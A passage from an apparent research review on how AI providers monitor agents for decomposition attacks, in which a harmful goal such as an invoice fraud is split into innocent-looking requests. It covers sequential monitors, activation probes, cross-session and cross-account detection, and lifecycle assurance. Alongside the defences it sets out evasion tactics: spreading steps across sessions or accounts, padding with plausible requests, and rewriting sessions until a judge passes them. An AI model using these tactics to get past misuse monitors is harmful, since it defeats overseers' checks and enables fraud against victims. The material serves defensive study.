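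Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the steps are independent among honest users and also among harmful users, so that within each population one step does not make another more likely. Real work seldom meets this condition. For example, an honest bookkeeper who wants an invoice template will often want a covering letter too. Suppose the 12 steps fall into three groups of four, and the steps in a group always occur together. The last three steps in each group then add no information, and the true ratio is 1.5³, or about 3.4. A monitor that multiplied all 12 ratios would overstate the evidence almost fortyfold and could wrongly flag honest people whose routine resembles a fraud.

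Dependence between requests can also hide evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that fraudsters make request A, which asks what suppliers a company pays, in 10% of their sessions and request D, the letter about a change of bank, in 10%. Honest users make each request just as often, so neither request alone is evidence of fraud. But fraudsters who make one request always make the other, while honest users make both in only 0.1% of sessions, because a supplier's bookkeeper has no need to look up a customer's other suppliers. The pair is therefore 100 times as likely in a fraudster's session as in an honest user's. A monitor that scored A and D separately and multiplied the results would get a ratio of 1, meaning no evidence either way.

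This is a good reason to have a language model read the steps together instead of adding up a score for each. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) briefly describes one statistical alternative, ChainWatch, which applies a hidden Markov model to sequences of tool calls. The model assumes that an attack moves through six unseen stages and that each observed step depends on the current stage, so it can represent some of the dependence between steps that simple multiplication ignores.

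A monitor that keeps a running score needs a rule for how long old evidence counts. He et al. update the score with *s*ₜ = *γs*ₜ₋₁ + *u*ₜ, where *u*ₜ measures how far the current step deviates and *γ* controls how quickly earlier deviations fade. If *γ* were 0.9, a deviation would count for only 28% of its original weight after 12 further steps. Fading stops a long, slightly odd session from eventually setting off an alarm, but it also lets a fraudster weaken earlier evidence by putting a dozen harmless requests between B and C.

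### The sequential monitor

Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2025) built the best-known monitor specifically for decomposition attacks and described it in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*. They presented the final version of the paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, and the figures below for their own tests come from that version.

They first built a dataset, DecomposedHarm, of 4,634 tasks covering agent work, image generation and question answering. Each task has a version split into benign-looking pieces. The split attacks succeeded against GPT-4o 87% of the time on average. Pramod and colleagues, who reused the agent tasks, report that they comprise 582 harmful sequences and 583 harmless ones. The harmful sequences run from 3 to 13 requests, with a median of 7, and a label marks the request at which the harmful goal becomes achievable.

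The monitor is a small language model with a carefully written prompt, separate from the agent. In the invoice fraud, it would work like this:

1. The fraudster sends A, and then B. The monitor reads A and B together and estimates the probability that they serve a harmful purpose.
2. If the estimate is below a threshold, the agent carries on.
3. The fraudster sends C. The monitor now reads A, B and C and makes a new estimate, and so on up to E.
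4. If an estimate reaches the threshold, the monitor raises a flag. In the scoring, the flag counts as a success only if it comes no later than the labelled request.

Some versions of the prompt ask only for the probability. Others add a list of harm categories or worked examples. One asks the model to propose up to five hypotheses about the user's goal and rate how likely each is to be harmful. That version seems well suited to the invoice fraud, where the monitor has to infer a plan that nobody has mentioned.

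Chen and colleagues report a defence success rate of 93%, better than the guard model Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini, with 90% lower cost and 50% less delay. They call guarding against these attacks "surprisingly easy". The re-run by Pramod and colleagues is useful because a defence rate means little unless we know how many honest users the defence also stops. They ran nine of the original prompts on Gemma 4. Five caught between 93% and 95% of the attacks within the 10% false positive cap. The four with worked examples could not meet the cap because they gave the maximum score to between 10% and 31% of the harmless trajectories. A similar defence rate is therefore possible with a different model, if one picks the right prompt and accepts many false alarms.

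It is less clear that the attacks were hard to spot. A monitor that read only the agent's latest message caught 78% of them, but it should have done little better than chance if every piece were innocuous. In one task, the agent poses as a company's IT department, emails employees to collect their passwords, and logs in with them. A monitor could flag that login without seeing the earlier steps. The invoice fraud is closer to the stricter test set of Kothamasu and colleagues, where guard models missed nearly every piece, so "surprisingly easy" is probably too optimistic for that fraud.

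An attacker might try to evade a cumulative monitor by burying the attack among unrelated tasks. Chen and colleagues report that their monitor remained robust when they combined large numbers of random tasks with an automated search for better attacks. Pramod and colleagues tried a milder version, giving each gap between harmful requests a 50% chance of containing a harmless one. Recall fell with every monitor, but only by one to five percentage points. This fits the arithmetic, because a request that is equally likely under both plans has a ratio of 1 and leaves the product unchanged, as long as the monitor doesn't drop the other ratios or average them away.

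Random tasks do little to disguise fraud, though, so a careful fraudster would add requests typical of real bookkeeping, such as reconciling last month's payments. If 12 of these were each 1.5 times likelier to come from an honest user, a monitor that treated them as genuine would return to a ratio of 1. Pramod and colleagues acknowledge that a good score on their fixed benchmark does not measure robustness against a deliberate adversary.

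The cost savings depend on using a small model, and early evidence that a small model can do the job is encouraging. On the decomposition trajectories without inserted tasks, a two-billion-parameter monitor that read the whole session reached an AUC of 0.94, though it still had to re-read the session for every judgement.

### Reading the model's activations

A provider can avoid most of the re-reading by using computation the agent's model has already done. For each token, a language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, in each of its layers. These depend on the earlier text as well as the current token. A probe is a small classifier that reads the activations and estimates whether something harmful is happening. Researchers at Anthropic found in 2025 that simple linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model and required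 almost no extra computation.

Probes can also serve as a first filter. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a cascade in which a low-compute first stage passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier instead of refusing them, so the first stage can have a higher false alarm rate. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* reports that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have deployed cascades that start with a probe.

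Reflection AI's Iris Cyber Probe is a more ambitious version, meant to be accurate enough to work without a second stage. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built it for Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters whose weights, as Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, reports, the company released on 16 October 2026. For every token, the probe does the following:

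1. It takes the 5,120 numbers entering one of Beam's middle layers and condenses them to 64.
2. It combines those 64 with a running state of 128 numbers carried over from the previous token. This makes it a recurrent classifier.
3. It converts the updated state into a harm score between 0 and 1, and raises a flag if the score crosses a threshold.

The probe has about 350,000 parameters, less than a millionth as many as Beam. Its running state stays the same size, so processing the hundred-thousandth token takes no more compute than processing the first.

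Alfano and colleagues trained it on more than a million labelled chunks, each a distinct request, action or explanation within a session. A language model divided the sessions into chunks and labelled each one by answering a fixed set of policy questions, with the earlier conversation as context. The sessions came from automated attacks on agents, real deployments and outside vendors.

The main comparison is with Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model used as a text monitor, which read each chunk with its preceding context. The table also includes a simpler probe with no running state. The team set each monitor's threshold on a separate validation set so that the monitor flagged at most 5% or 1% of the harmless sessions in that set.

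| Harmful cases caught | Iris | Probe without running state | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunks, 5% setting | 93.1% | 83.3% | 72.7% |
| Whole sessions, 5% setting | 94.1% | 92.7% | 92.6% |
| Chunks, 1% setting | 65.0% | 50.3% | 27.7% |
| Whole sessions, 1% setting | 80.2% | 75.7% | 64.9% |

Iris's 20-point lead in the first row is in locating harm within a session, and Iris also flags more harmless chunks than Kimi K3 (10.8% against 7.2%). A provider who only wants to find the sessions that contain misuse would gain just 1.5 points at the 5% setting. The gain is larger at the 1% setting, which is closer to what a provider could use, but Iris misses a fifth of the harmful sessions there.

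The probe without a running state does surprisingly well on whole sessions. This is probably because Beam has already processed the conversation, so its activations contain much of the context that a text monitor would have to re-read.

The false alarm rate depended heavily on the kind of work. At the 5% setting, Iris flagged 18 of 3,217 harmless sessions of ordinary programming (0.56%). In the main test set, it flagged 6.9% of the harmless sessions from real deployments and about 19% of those from one security vendor, although the vendor's sample was small. Customers who test networks professionally can therefore expect far more interruptions than web developers.

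The probe reduced Beam's output only slightly. With Beam running on four graphics processors and serving 64 users at once, output fell by 4.8% when the probe shared one of those processors, and by 0.6% when it had a fifth processor to itself, which meant using 25% more hardware.

Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had already got past Beam's own safeguards. With the probe, the share of attack attempts that succeeded unflagged fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. However, the attacker had received no feedback from the probe and so could not adapt to it. Even so, at least one attack succeeded unflagged for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours tested.

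None of these tests isolates decomposition attacks. The closest example is a session in which the user presents the destruction of a company's billing records as routine offboarding. Iris flagged both the request and the agent's action, while Kimi K3 flagged neither, but this is one selected case. Iris also covers only cyber misuse, so it has no training relevant to the invoice fraud. In addition, only someone who runs the model can read its activations.

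Long sessions remain difficult for probes. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that existing designs performed poorly when moved from short texts to long ones, and proposed new designs that handle the change better. Iris was trained on long sessions, but its accuracy still declined as more text preceded a chunk, as did that of the other monitors compared. Only 29 sessions in that analysis had chunks preceded by at least 128,000 tokens, so Iris's performance on the longest sessions is uncertain.

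### A probe for whole trajectories

TACIT, by Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, also reads activations, but it gives one verdict on a complete trajectory. As tested, it is closer to a review after the session ends, whereas Iris can interrupt an agent mid-sentence.

Jiao and Anderson looked at harm that depends on how an action relates to its context. In one example, a user asks an agent to reconcile an invoice, and the agent pays it. The supplier and amount are correct, but the user never authorised a payment. This is an agent's error, not misuse, but as in the invoice fraud, no message looks harmful on its own.

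One study built pairs of trajectories with identical messages and actions that differed only in the description of the tool the agent called, which made one trajectory in each pair unsafe. Three existing guard models did no better than chance at scoring the unsafe trajectory higher. But a simple linear readout of the guards' activations ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly, so the guards had computed the relevant information even though their verdicts did not reflect it. The same kind of readout ranked up to 98% correctly in general-purpose models.

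TACIT uses that information. On six sets of agent trajectories, its best version averaged 86.2 on macro-F1, against 62.3 for the strongest existing guard. Macro-F1 is a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall and gives the safe and unsafe classes equal weight. When Jiao and Anderson left each set out of training in turn and tested on it, TACIT's average fell to 65.7, against 61.1 for the same guard, so most of its lead had come from training on examples similar to the test.

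That result is a reason for caution about Iris too, because its training and test sessions came from the same sources and real fraud may look different. A provider can adapt the sequential monitor to a new kind of fraud by rewriting a prompt, whereas a probe needs new labelled examples and another round of training.

### Where the evidence runs out

All of these monitors depend on the fraudster staying in one session. The sequential monitor's list of requests begins with the session, TACIT reads one trajectory, and Iris resets its running state to zero for each new conversation. If the fraudster sends requests A to E in five separate sessions, a cumulative monitor evaluates each request on its own.

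The fraudster can weaken the evidence in each session by spreading the steps across several sessions. Twelve independent steps, each with a ratio of 1.5, give a combined ratio of about 130 in one session. Spread over four sessions of three steps each, they give about 3.4 per session, and over twelve sessions they give 1.5. The provider's logs still contain all the evidence, but a monitor that checks each session separately won't combine it.

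## Linking evidence across sessions and accounts

An agent starts each session with no knowledge of earlier ones, but the fraudster remembers them all. To notice the fraud, the provider has to keep records that span all of the fraudster's sessions. *SoK* (2026), a survey of multi-turn attacks on language models, also concludes that reliable detection requires linking sessions when attackers split a goal across isolated ones.

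A provider can't re-read every past session for each new request, so it has to choose what to keep. It also has to decide which sessions to read together, which can be very hard when a fraudster uses several accounts.

### A memory for each user

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) sets out to measure both the attack and the defence. The attacker owns a weak model with no safeguards and can query a strong model that refuses harmful requests. The weak model splits the task into questions for the strong model, then assembles the answers. The defender can see every query from an account, across all its sessions, and tries to block the user before they finish the task.

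They measure the harm as misuse uplift, the extra success that the strong model gives the attacker on a set of tasks *T*:

Δ(*T*) = *r*(attack, *T*) − *r*(weak, *T*).

Here *r*(attack, *T*) is the share of the tasks that the attacker completes with the strong model's help, and *r*(weak, *T*) is the share that the weak model completes alone.

To measure uplift, a tester needs questions that the strong model refuses to answer and that are too hard for the weak model. Existing question sets were poorly suited to this. For instance, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in a leading set on hazardous knowledge. The team had GPT-4.1 rewrite such questions into more dangerous ones. They kept a question only if several strong models agreed on the answer, safety-trained Claude models refused it, and weak models usually got it wrong. Of 4,800 candidates, 50 biology questions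 met these criteria, along with some on cybersecurity.

Decomposing these questions worked best against the models that refused most. GPT-5 gave the right answer to 1.3% of the biology questions when asked directly, 18.7% with the best conventional jailbreak, and 50.6% with decomposition. The questions are multiple-choice and the weak model gives the final answer, so some of the rise from decomposition may be lucky guessing. Against o3-mini, which answered 78% of the questions when asked directly, decomposition reached 81%, slightly less than the best jailbreak.

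The pieces were also hard to detect one at a time. Even a guard model trained on examples of these attacks separated harmful from harmless pieces with an AUC of only 0.76, compared with 0.89 for jailbreak prompts. The test was demanding because the harmless pieces came from same-field questions that models don't refuse to answer.

The team then tried two kinds of memory. A rolling window keeps a user's most recent queries, up to about a hundred. It worked when half the queries were harmful, but an attacker can push the evidence out of the window by asking enough harmless questions. A buffer instead keeps up to 30 of the most suspicious queries, however old, and a language model reads them with each new query. With Llama 3 70B, the buffer raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. With the smaller trained guard model, the AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the buffer is of limited use unless the model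 can identify what the queries have in common. Large amounts of harmless padding still increased false alarms for every classifier tested.

The buffer is particularly weak against the invoice fraud because it ranks each query by how suspicious it looks alone. Request A, a summary of regular suppliers, hardly looks suspicious. Over a year of office work, a user could easily make 30 requests that look more suspicious, and the buffer would then have dropped A before D arrived.

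All of this assumes that the attacker keeps one account. The team acknowledges that an attacker could rotate accounts, but notes that this takes effort because each new account may need its own payment details, and that the rotation may itself look unusual.

### Clustering requests from different accounts

Brown and colleagues, a partly overlapping team, dropped the single-account assumption in 2026. They first built the distributed attack mentioned earlier, in which a weak model directs stronger agents that lack the full context. On ten hard security exercises, the weak model's success rate was 0% alone, 40.0% with the stronger agents, and 36.7% when the tasks given to them were disguised as ordinary engineering, so hiding the purpose reduced success only slightly.

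In the same experiment, a much stronger planner, GLM-5, solved 90% of the exercises alone and did no better when it delegated disguised tasks. An attacker who already has a capable model without safeguards therefore has little reason to use this attack.

At modest false positive rates, a standard monitor caught nearly every decomposition attack that stayed in one session, but only about 20% of the distributed ones. The online stateful monitor is meant to catch more of them while the traffic is still arriving. For each new request, it works as follows:

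1. A standard monitor reads the request and the rest of its session, and gives it a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. An embedding model converts the text into a list of numbers, *e*ₜ. Texts with similar content get similar lists.
3. The system compares *e*ₜ with the centre *c*ⱼ of every existing cluster of requests, and finds the cluster with the largest dot product ⟨*e*ₜ, *c*ⱼ⟩. If the match is close enough, the request joins that cluster and shifts its centre slightly. If not, the request starts a new cluster.
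4. Each cluster keeps a list of its suspicious contexts, sorted by score and without duplicates, whichever accounts they came from. The system adds up the *k* highest scores.
5. If the new request scores high by itself, or if the cluster's total passes a threshold and enough of its entries are suspicious, a second language model reads the request alongside the most suspicious related cases. It then allows or refuses the request.

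Suppose the provider reviews any request that scores above 0.8 and any cluster whose five highest scores total more than 1.8 (these figures are invented). Five requests from five different accounts, each scoring 0.4, would all pass a standard monitor. But if they fall into one cluster, their scores total 2.0, so the second model reviews them together.

The clusters keep the work manageable. The system compares a new request with a few cluster centres instead of every past conversation, and most requests never reach the second model.

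Brown and colleagues tested the monitor by hiding distributed attacks in recorded traffic from coding and web agents. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught 65.8% of the attack campaigns at a false positive rate of 1.47%, while the best standard monitor caught 55% at the same rate. At that rate, a monitor would refuse something in about 400 harmless conversations in a stream of 27,200 harmless and 272 harmful ones.

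The stateful monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. With ten harmless conversations per harmful one, it caught between 81% and 87% of campaigns at false positive rates of roughly 2.4% to 3.1%. With 100 harmless conversations per harmful one, it caught 85% at a false positive rate of 4.3%, still clearly better than the 9% a standard monitor needed. But in real traffic, misuse is much rarer than one conversation in a hundred.

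These recall figures are also generous because a campaign counts as caught if the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests, even though the attacker may still finish the job from another account. The harmless traffic was also mostly ordinary programming and web tasks, which are easier to distinguish from hacking than legitimate security testing would be.

In a two-month exercise, six red-teamers with full access to the monitor found weaknesses, which the team used to improve it. The monitor was also useful against ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of them across accounts.

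### Fragments that do not resemble each other

Clustering works only if the pieces of an attack leave related traces. The pieces of a hacking task often do, because they concern the same files or target. The invoice fraud leaves fewer related traces, since requests A and B concern the same company but the template, the letter and the email schedule don't have to mention it. An embedding model would probably place C among thousands of other requests for invoice templates and E among requests about email. Each would also get a low suspicion score, so no cluster's total would rise much.

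Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, trained a small embedding model with 22 million parameters on pairs of questions from the same project, so that it would place such questions close together. Their example is someone who plans to sell fake concert tickets and asks separately about ticket security features, home printing, photographs for online listings, and resale sites. An ordinary embedding model places these questions far apart because they concern different subjects. When a new question arrives, their system retrieves the nearest past questions and gives them all to a guard model, which infers the likely goal.

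They tested this on tasks from the dataset that Chen and colleagues built for the sequential monitor, with the questions reworded. An eight-billion-parameter guard recognised 52% of the harmful cases when given one retrieved question for context and 74% when given five. When the same small model retrieved the five questions without the special training, the guard recognised 68%. Precision stayed at about 91%, though harmful projects were common in the test set.

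Retrieval was much less reliable when the bank contained similar-looking questions from other projects. In a bank of 50,000 real user queries, the trained model's top result came from the right project 96% of the time. This fell to 77% after the team added five lookalike questions for each test question. Harmful projects were affected most. With these lookalikes and some competing projects in the bank, the five retrieval models found a matching piece first for only 51% to 62% of questions from harmful projects, compared with 88% to 96% for harmless ones. In the invoice fraud case, honest bookkeepers would ask similar-looking questions too, and far more than five of them.

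### Recording what a user has obtained

The detector in *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) records which components a user has obtained from the agent and ignores the reasons the user gave. Stated reasons are weak evidence because a user can describe any request as homework, a site migration or a film prop, while what the agent has provided is harder to disguise.

The researchers first tested how much an attacker gains by starting new sessions. Experts split two harmful projects, a phishing kit and an improvised incendiary device, into components. The researchers gave these to nine models in three ways: all in one prompt, one after another in a single conversation, or each in a new session that received only the results it needed. They ran each combination of project, model and method 20 times, for 1,080 runs in total, and counted a run as successful if the combined results earned at least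 half the points on a checklist.

On average, the attack succeeded in 18.7% of runs with a single turn, 26% with one multi-turn session, and 37.4% with many sessions. Refusals made up a smaller share of the failures when the components were in separate sessions, which suggests that the models refused less often because each session contained less of the task. Results varied widely between models, and splitting the work made no meaningful difference for two of the nine. All three percentages also depend on the half-marks threshold, which is a convention.

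Magnet needs a list of the components of each known kind of attack, which experts write in advance. For the invoice fraud, the list would be A to E. After each session, a language model reads only the agent's outputs and writes a row of bits, one for each component, with a 1 if the session produced that component. The system then combines the rows with a bitwise OR, which gives a 1 wherever any row has a 1:

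*V* = *v*₁ ∨ *v*₂ ∨ … ∨ *v*ₙ.

Suppose the fraudster obtains the supplier summary in one session, the name of the person who handles invoices in another, and both the template and the email schedule in a third:

| Session | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Combined | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The rows 10000, 01000 and 00101 combine to 11101. The user now has four of the five components and lacks only the letter about the change of bank. If the provider's threshold is 80%, Magnet flags the account before the fraudster asks for the letter. A reviewer can also see exactly why Magnet flagged it, which is harder with a single suspicion score.

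The record keeps A even if the user later does something more suspicious, whereas a buffer of suspicious messages could drop it. Harmless sessions and repeats add nothing to the record, so the fraudster can't dilute the evidence by waiting or by asking for a hundred recipes in between.

Isak and Dressman compared three detectors, all using the same language model, on 336 scenarios. Recall was 44.6% for a detector that judged each session separately, 72.0% for one that kept a compressed history of the 20 messages closest to known attack components, and 75.0% for Magnet. Precision was similar, at 96.2% for the separate sessions, 94.5% for the compressed history and about 95% for Magnet (calculated from its reported F1 score of 84.0%).

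Most of the improvement therefore came from looking across sessions at all. Magnet itself added three percentage points, or about five attacks if half the scenarios were attacks. Isak and Dressman argue that Magnet's real advantage is that it is harder to manipulate. They copied one session of each attack many times to crowd other evidence out of the compressed history. With 25 copies, the compressed detector's recall fell from 59% to 43%, and Magnet's fell from 73% to 66%.

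The results in between are less consistent. At 15 copies, the compressed detector caught 71% and Magnet only 62%. Repeating a session can't remove a component from an OR, so Magnet's recall should not have changed. The changes presumably come from the language model, which may recognise a component on one reading and miss it on the next. Variation of that size makes a three-point lead hard to rely on, although the compressed detector's sharp drop at 20 and 25 copies looks real.

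A record that never shrinks also causes trouble for honest users. Suppose an office worker has a 5% chance each month of obtaining any given component for ordinary reasons, independently of the others. The chance of having at least four of the five is about 0.003% after one month and about 54% after two years. These figures are invented, but the chance would rise over time with any permanent record. Letting old entries expire would help honest users, but it would also help a fraudster who is willing to wait. The test did not cover this problem because its harmless cases came from public chat logs and failed attacks, not from years of one person's work.

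Because Magnet counts components from expert lists, it cannot detect a new fraud whose components nobody has written down, which is the usual weakness of detectors that look for known signatures. Magnet also relies on everything happening under one user ID. If the fraudster uses a separate account for each session in the table, the provider has three records with one or two components each, and none comes near the threshold. Isak and Dressman suggest linking activity by payment method, device or network address instead, but did not test this.

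### Keeping less can work better than keeping everything

A provider with enough computing power might skip the selection and give a model the whole history. Azarafrooz (*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, 2026) tested that idea with a benchmark of 54 scenarios: 26 attacks, each of a different type, 14 cases of ordinary work, and 14 cases of harmless work that resembles an attack, such as a long run of routine approvals followed by another request for approval.

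Azarafrooz used one Claude model as the judge and had it read either each session alone, the full log of every session, or a memory of 50 entries selected by a ranking method. In a second version of the benchmark, another model rewrote the suspicious sessions to sound innocent while keeping details such as file paths and web addresses. It made up to six attempts per session, stopping once the judge passed the session when reading it alone.

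| What the judge read | Attacks caught, original wording | Attacks caught, after rewriting | False alarms, ordinary work | False alarms, attack-like work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| 50 selected entries | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The drop in the first row is partly a result of the setup, because the rewriter was working against that same judge. The second row is more informative. The full log fit within the model's context window, so the model had all the evidence, but it still missed half the rewritten attacks. It did better when given a small selection, and it also raised fewer false alarms. Evidently, too much irrelevant material can make a monitor fail even when it has all the evidence.

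Azarafrooz warns that the scenarios are too few to support fine rankings, and all were run with one family of models and first-draft prompts. The lead after rewriting is based on five or six attacks. Many of the scenarios also involve manipulating an organisation's agent, for instance by planting instructions in its memory, unlike cases where a user simply collects help from an agent.

Isak and Dressman built their compressed detector on this design, and they object that nobody can know in advance which harmless-looking fragment will matter. That is a fair criticism of ranking messages by how suspicious they look. Magnet compresses the history even further, to a few bits per session, but it can do so safely because the expert has already listed what matters. Magnet's record is probably better for a known fraud with a known list of parts, but a selection of odd-looking messages at least has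 a chance of containing something useful about an attack that nobody has described.

### Accounts that cannot be linked

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao et al., 2026) raises the most serious objection to all these defences. Suppose five new accounts make requests A to E. A single fraudster might control all five and combine the answers, or five strangers might each want one of the answers for honest reasons. If the requests, their timing and the account details are the same in both cases, the provider's records are identical, and any monitor that works from those records must treat the two cases alike. A better language model can't help, because the records don't show who ends up with the answers.

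They also work out what protection costs in this situation. In the simplest case, the attacker tries each request once and the provider can't distinguish the attacker's requests from honest ones for the same thing. The provider can stop the fraud by blocking just one component, so it should choose the one that the fewest honest users need. If *n* honest users ask for that component and the provider is willing to block *b* of them, the attacker's best achievable success rate for the defender is

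max(0, 1 − *b*/*n*).

If 200 honest users want a letter about a change of bank and the provider is willing to block 10 of them, the fraud still succeeds 95% of the time. To be certain of stopping it, the provider has to refuse all such requests.

A provider can block attacks with fewer wrongful refusals if honest users keep returning through accounts it recognises, because requests from new accounts then stand out. In one calculation on their data, Sun and colleagues found that a provider could stop every attack that tried each step only once while refusing just 0.8% of comparable honest requests. When honest users also arrived through new accounts, the provider had to refuse 17.5% to get the same protection. Even with recognisable honest users, the result depended on the attacker giving up after one refusal. If the attacker could try each step twice, the attack success rate rose to 37%,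 and with sixteen attempts to 92%.

Their experiments used 91 programming tasks with harmful purposes and 11,393 honest requests for the same pieces of code. They required each defence to refuse at most 1% of these requests and at most 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Of the practical defences that met both limits, the best still let 97.6% of attacks through on the first attempt. A monitor adapted from the clustering design of Brown and colleagues blocked nothing at its chosen setting.

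This is consistent with the 65.8% recall that Brown and colleagues measured, because they left in traces that might connect an attacker's requests, while Sun and colleagues deliberately removed them by shuffling which of several equivalent requests counted as the attacker's. How much a stateful monitor can achieve therefore depends on how carefully real attackers remove such traces, which neither experiment measures. The attackers whose logs Talos found were not careful, but a patient fraudster who makes five plain office requests may have very few traces to remove.

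Honest users' activity can also look connected. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, studied a different kind of distributed misuse, in which someone uses many accounts to collect a model's answers and train a copy of it. Khilar hid simulated campaigns of 50 accounts in real chat traffic. Monitors that examined each account separately caught almost none of the campaigns. A monitor that looked for groups of accounts with unusually similar patterns caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%.

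However, students with the same homework also ask similar questions, and so do a company's automated scripts. To be noticed, a campaign has to look more coordinated than every group of honest users active in the same week. When Khilar simulated a customer testing a model from several accounts, an earlier version of the monitor raised an alarm in about 80% of weeks, as often as it did for a real campaign. In the successful tests, attackers made up at least 14% of the accounts. When they made up 2.5% or less, still far more than a large provider should expect, Khilar found no detector that was both sensitive and reliable.

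Similarities between requests are more useful once the provider has identified some of the group's accounts by other means. When Khilar assumed that payment or network records had already exposed 30% of a campaign's accounts, the monitor could use the similarities to recover between 96% and 100% of all the accounts. That result used thresholds chosen in hindsight and assumed that the provider knew the size of the campaign, so a real investigation would do worse. It still suggests starting from accounts that investigators have good reason to suspect, then using the content of requests to find the rest. If a fraudster paid for all five accounts with the same card, for example, investigators could start from that link.

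## Assurance that continues for as long as a system is in use

In the tests described above, Brown and colleagues' clustering monitor caught 65.8% of attack campaigns at a false positive rate of 1.47%. Suppose a provider installs a similar monitor, tests it on its own traffic in March and gets a similar result. By June, the provider may have released a new model, and fraudsters may have changed how they split up their work. Lifecycle assurance is a way of deciding whether to keep relying on the March result. The provider keeps reviewing each safety claim for as long as the system is in use, gives it an expiry date, and states in advance which events would end it sooner.

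### Why a safety conclusion needs an expiry date

A list of conditions covers the changes that somebody foresaw, such as a new model or a new alert threshold. The expiry date forces somebody to check for everything else, including dozens of small adjustments that nobody thought important enough to report.

Continuing assurance requires more than watching the monitor's daily output. Vadlamani and colleagues treat auditing a deployed system as a statistical problem: estimating the risk that the system is breaking a stated rule, often when the true answers arrive late or never. In invoice fraud, for example, the victim may take weeks to discover that a payment went to the wrong account, and has little reason to tell an AI company about it. A fall in alerts could therefore mean that fraudsters have given up or that the monitor no longer detects them.

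Researchers have paid little attention to how long evidence about agents stays valid. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) sorts 262 papers on validating agents by their main concern, with 105 on behaviour and only 14 on validity over time. A single reviewer screened the papers, and the counts don't measure the quality of the research, but the gap is large. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists runtime assurance as one of ten principles for managing the risks of agents, and adds that the practices behind those principles vary considerably in maturity.

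### A register of evidence that is still valid

Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, sets out a detailed scheme for lifecycle assurance. R-BED stands for Risk-Based Evaluability Design. It applies to a model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data, safeguards and surroundings, because a change to any of these can make an old test result misleading. Srivastava argues that a company can keep its assurance current without constantly rerunning every test, by combining four activities:

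| Activity | When it happens | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar review | When evidence or permission to operate expires | Whether both are still current |
| Continuous monitoring | Continuously, or at intervals of up to a month | Whether a signal has crossed a preset threshold |
| Scheduled challenge | Monthly to yearly | Whether safeguards still work when someone attacks them or makes them fail |
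| Event-triggered reassessment | After a change, an incident, a near miss or an expansion of the agent's powers | Whether particular evidence survives the event |

Continuous monitoring and scheduled challenge are easy to confuse. Continuous monitoring relies on automatic checks, which can show that a misuse monitor raised its usual 300 alerts yesterday. Finding out whether the monitor would flag an invoice fraud requires a scheduled challenge, in which someone stages the fraud.

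The company keeps its test results in an Evidence Validity Register. Each record names the claim, the test, the exact configuration tested, the date, the person responsible and the date of the next review. It also lists the components on which the result depends, and how strongly. When a component changes, the size of the change and the strength of the dependency determine what happens to the evidence:

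| Size of the change | If the dependency is critical | If it is relevant | If it is peripheral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Review | Evidence stands | Evidence stands |
| Minor | Retest | Review | Evidence stands |
| Major | Evidence becomes invalid | Retest | Review |

"Review" means that a person confirms the evidence still holds. "Retest" means that the company must repeat the test before using the evidence for new decisions, though the evidence can still support an existing permission until a stated deadline. If the evidence becomes invalid, the claim returns to "unresolved", which Srivastava does not allow a company to treat as safe.

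This is more practical than discarding all the evidence after every update, but it works only if someone has listed the dependencies correctly. A harder problem is that twenty patches, each too small to require a retest, can add up to a very different monitor. Srivastava advises companies to limit accumulated changes, but doesn't say what the limit should be.

The company must choose the pass mark before the test and judge the result by the unfavourable end of its confidence interval. In Srivastava's invented example, testers try 25 times to force a customer-service agent to pay a refund above its limit, and the safeguards stop every attempt. The safeguards still fail the test, because with so few attempts the true failure rate could be as high as 13.7%, and the company had set a maximum of 10%. If the safeguards stopped all of 60 attempts, the upper bound would fall to 6% and they would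 pass.

Srivastava treats misuse separately from technical failure, because a person can misuse a system that is working as designed. The expected loss from misuse is

P(attempt) × P(success | attempt, controls) × E(severity | success).

The chance of an attempt depends partly on the controls, because attackers respond to them. Suppose, with invented figures, that one session in 10,000 is an attempted invoice fraud, one attempt in five succeeds, and each success costs the victim $5,000. The average loss is 10 cents per session. If the monitor weakens until two attempts in five succeed, and news of the weakness attracts four times as many fraudsters, the average loss rises to 80 cents. Testing the monitor would show the higher success rate but not the increase in attempts.

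Nobody has shown that the scheme reduces harm. Srivastava calls its thresholds, intervals and tables illustrative defaults, and lists seven untested hypotheses about its benefits, including that teams can keep the records at an acceptable cost and that independent testers find failures that a company's own team misses. Srivastava concedes that a record can satisfy every rule and still describe an unsafe system if the tests were poor. For now, the scheme is mainly useful as a list of decisions that a company would otherwise leave vague.

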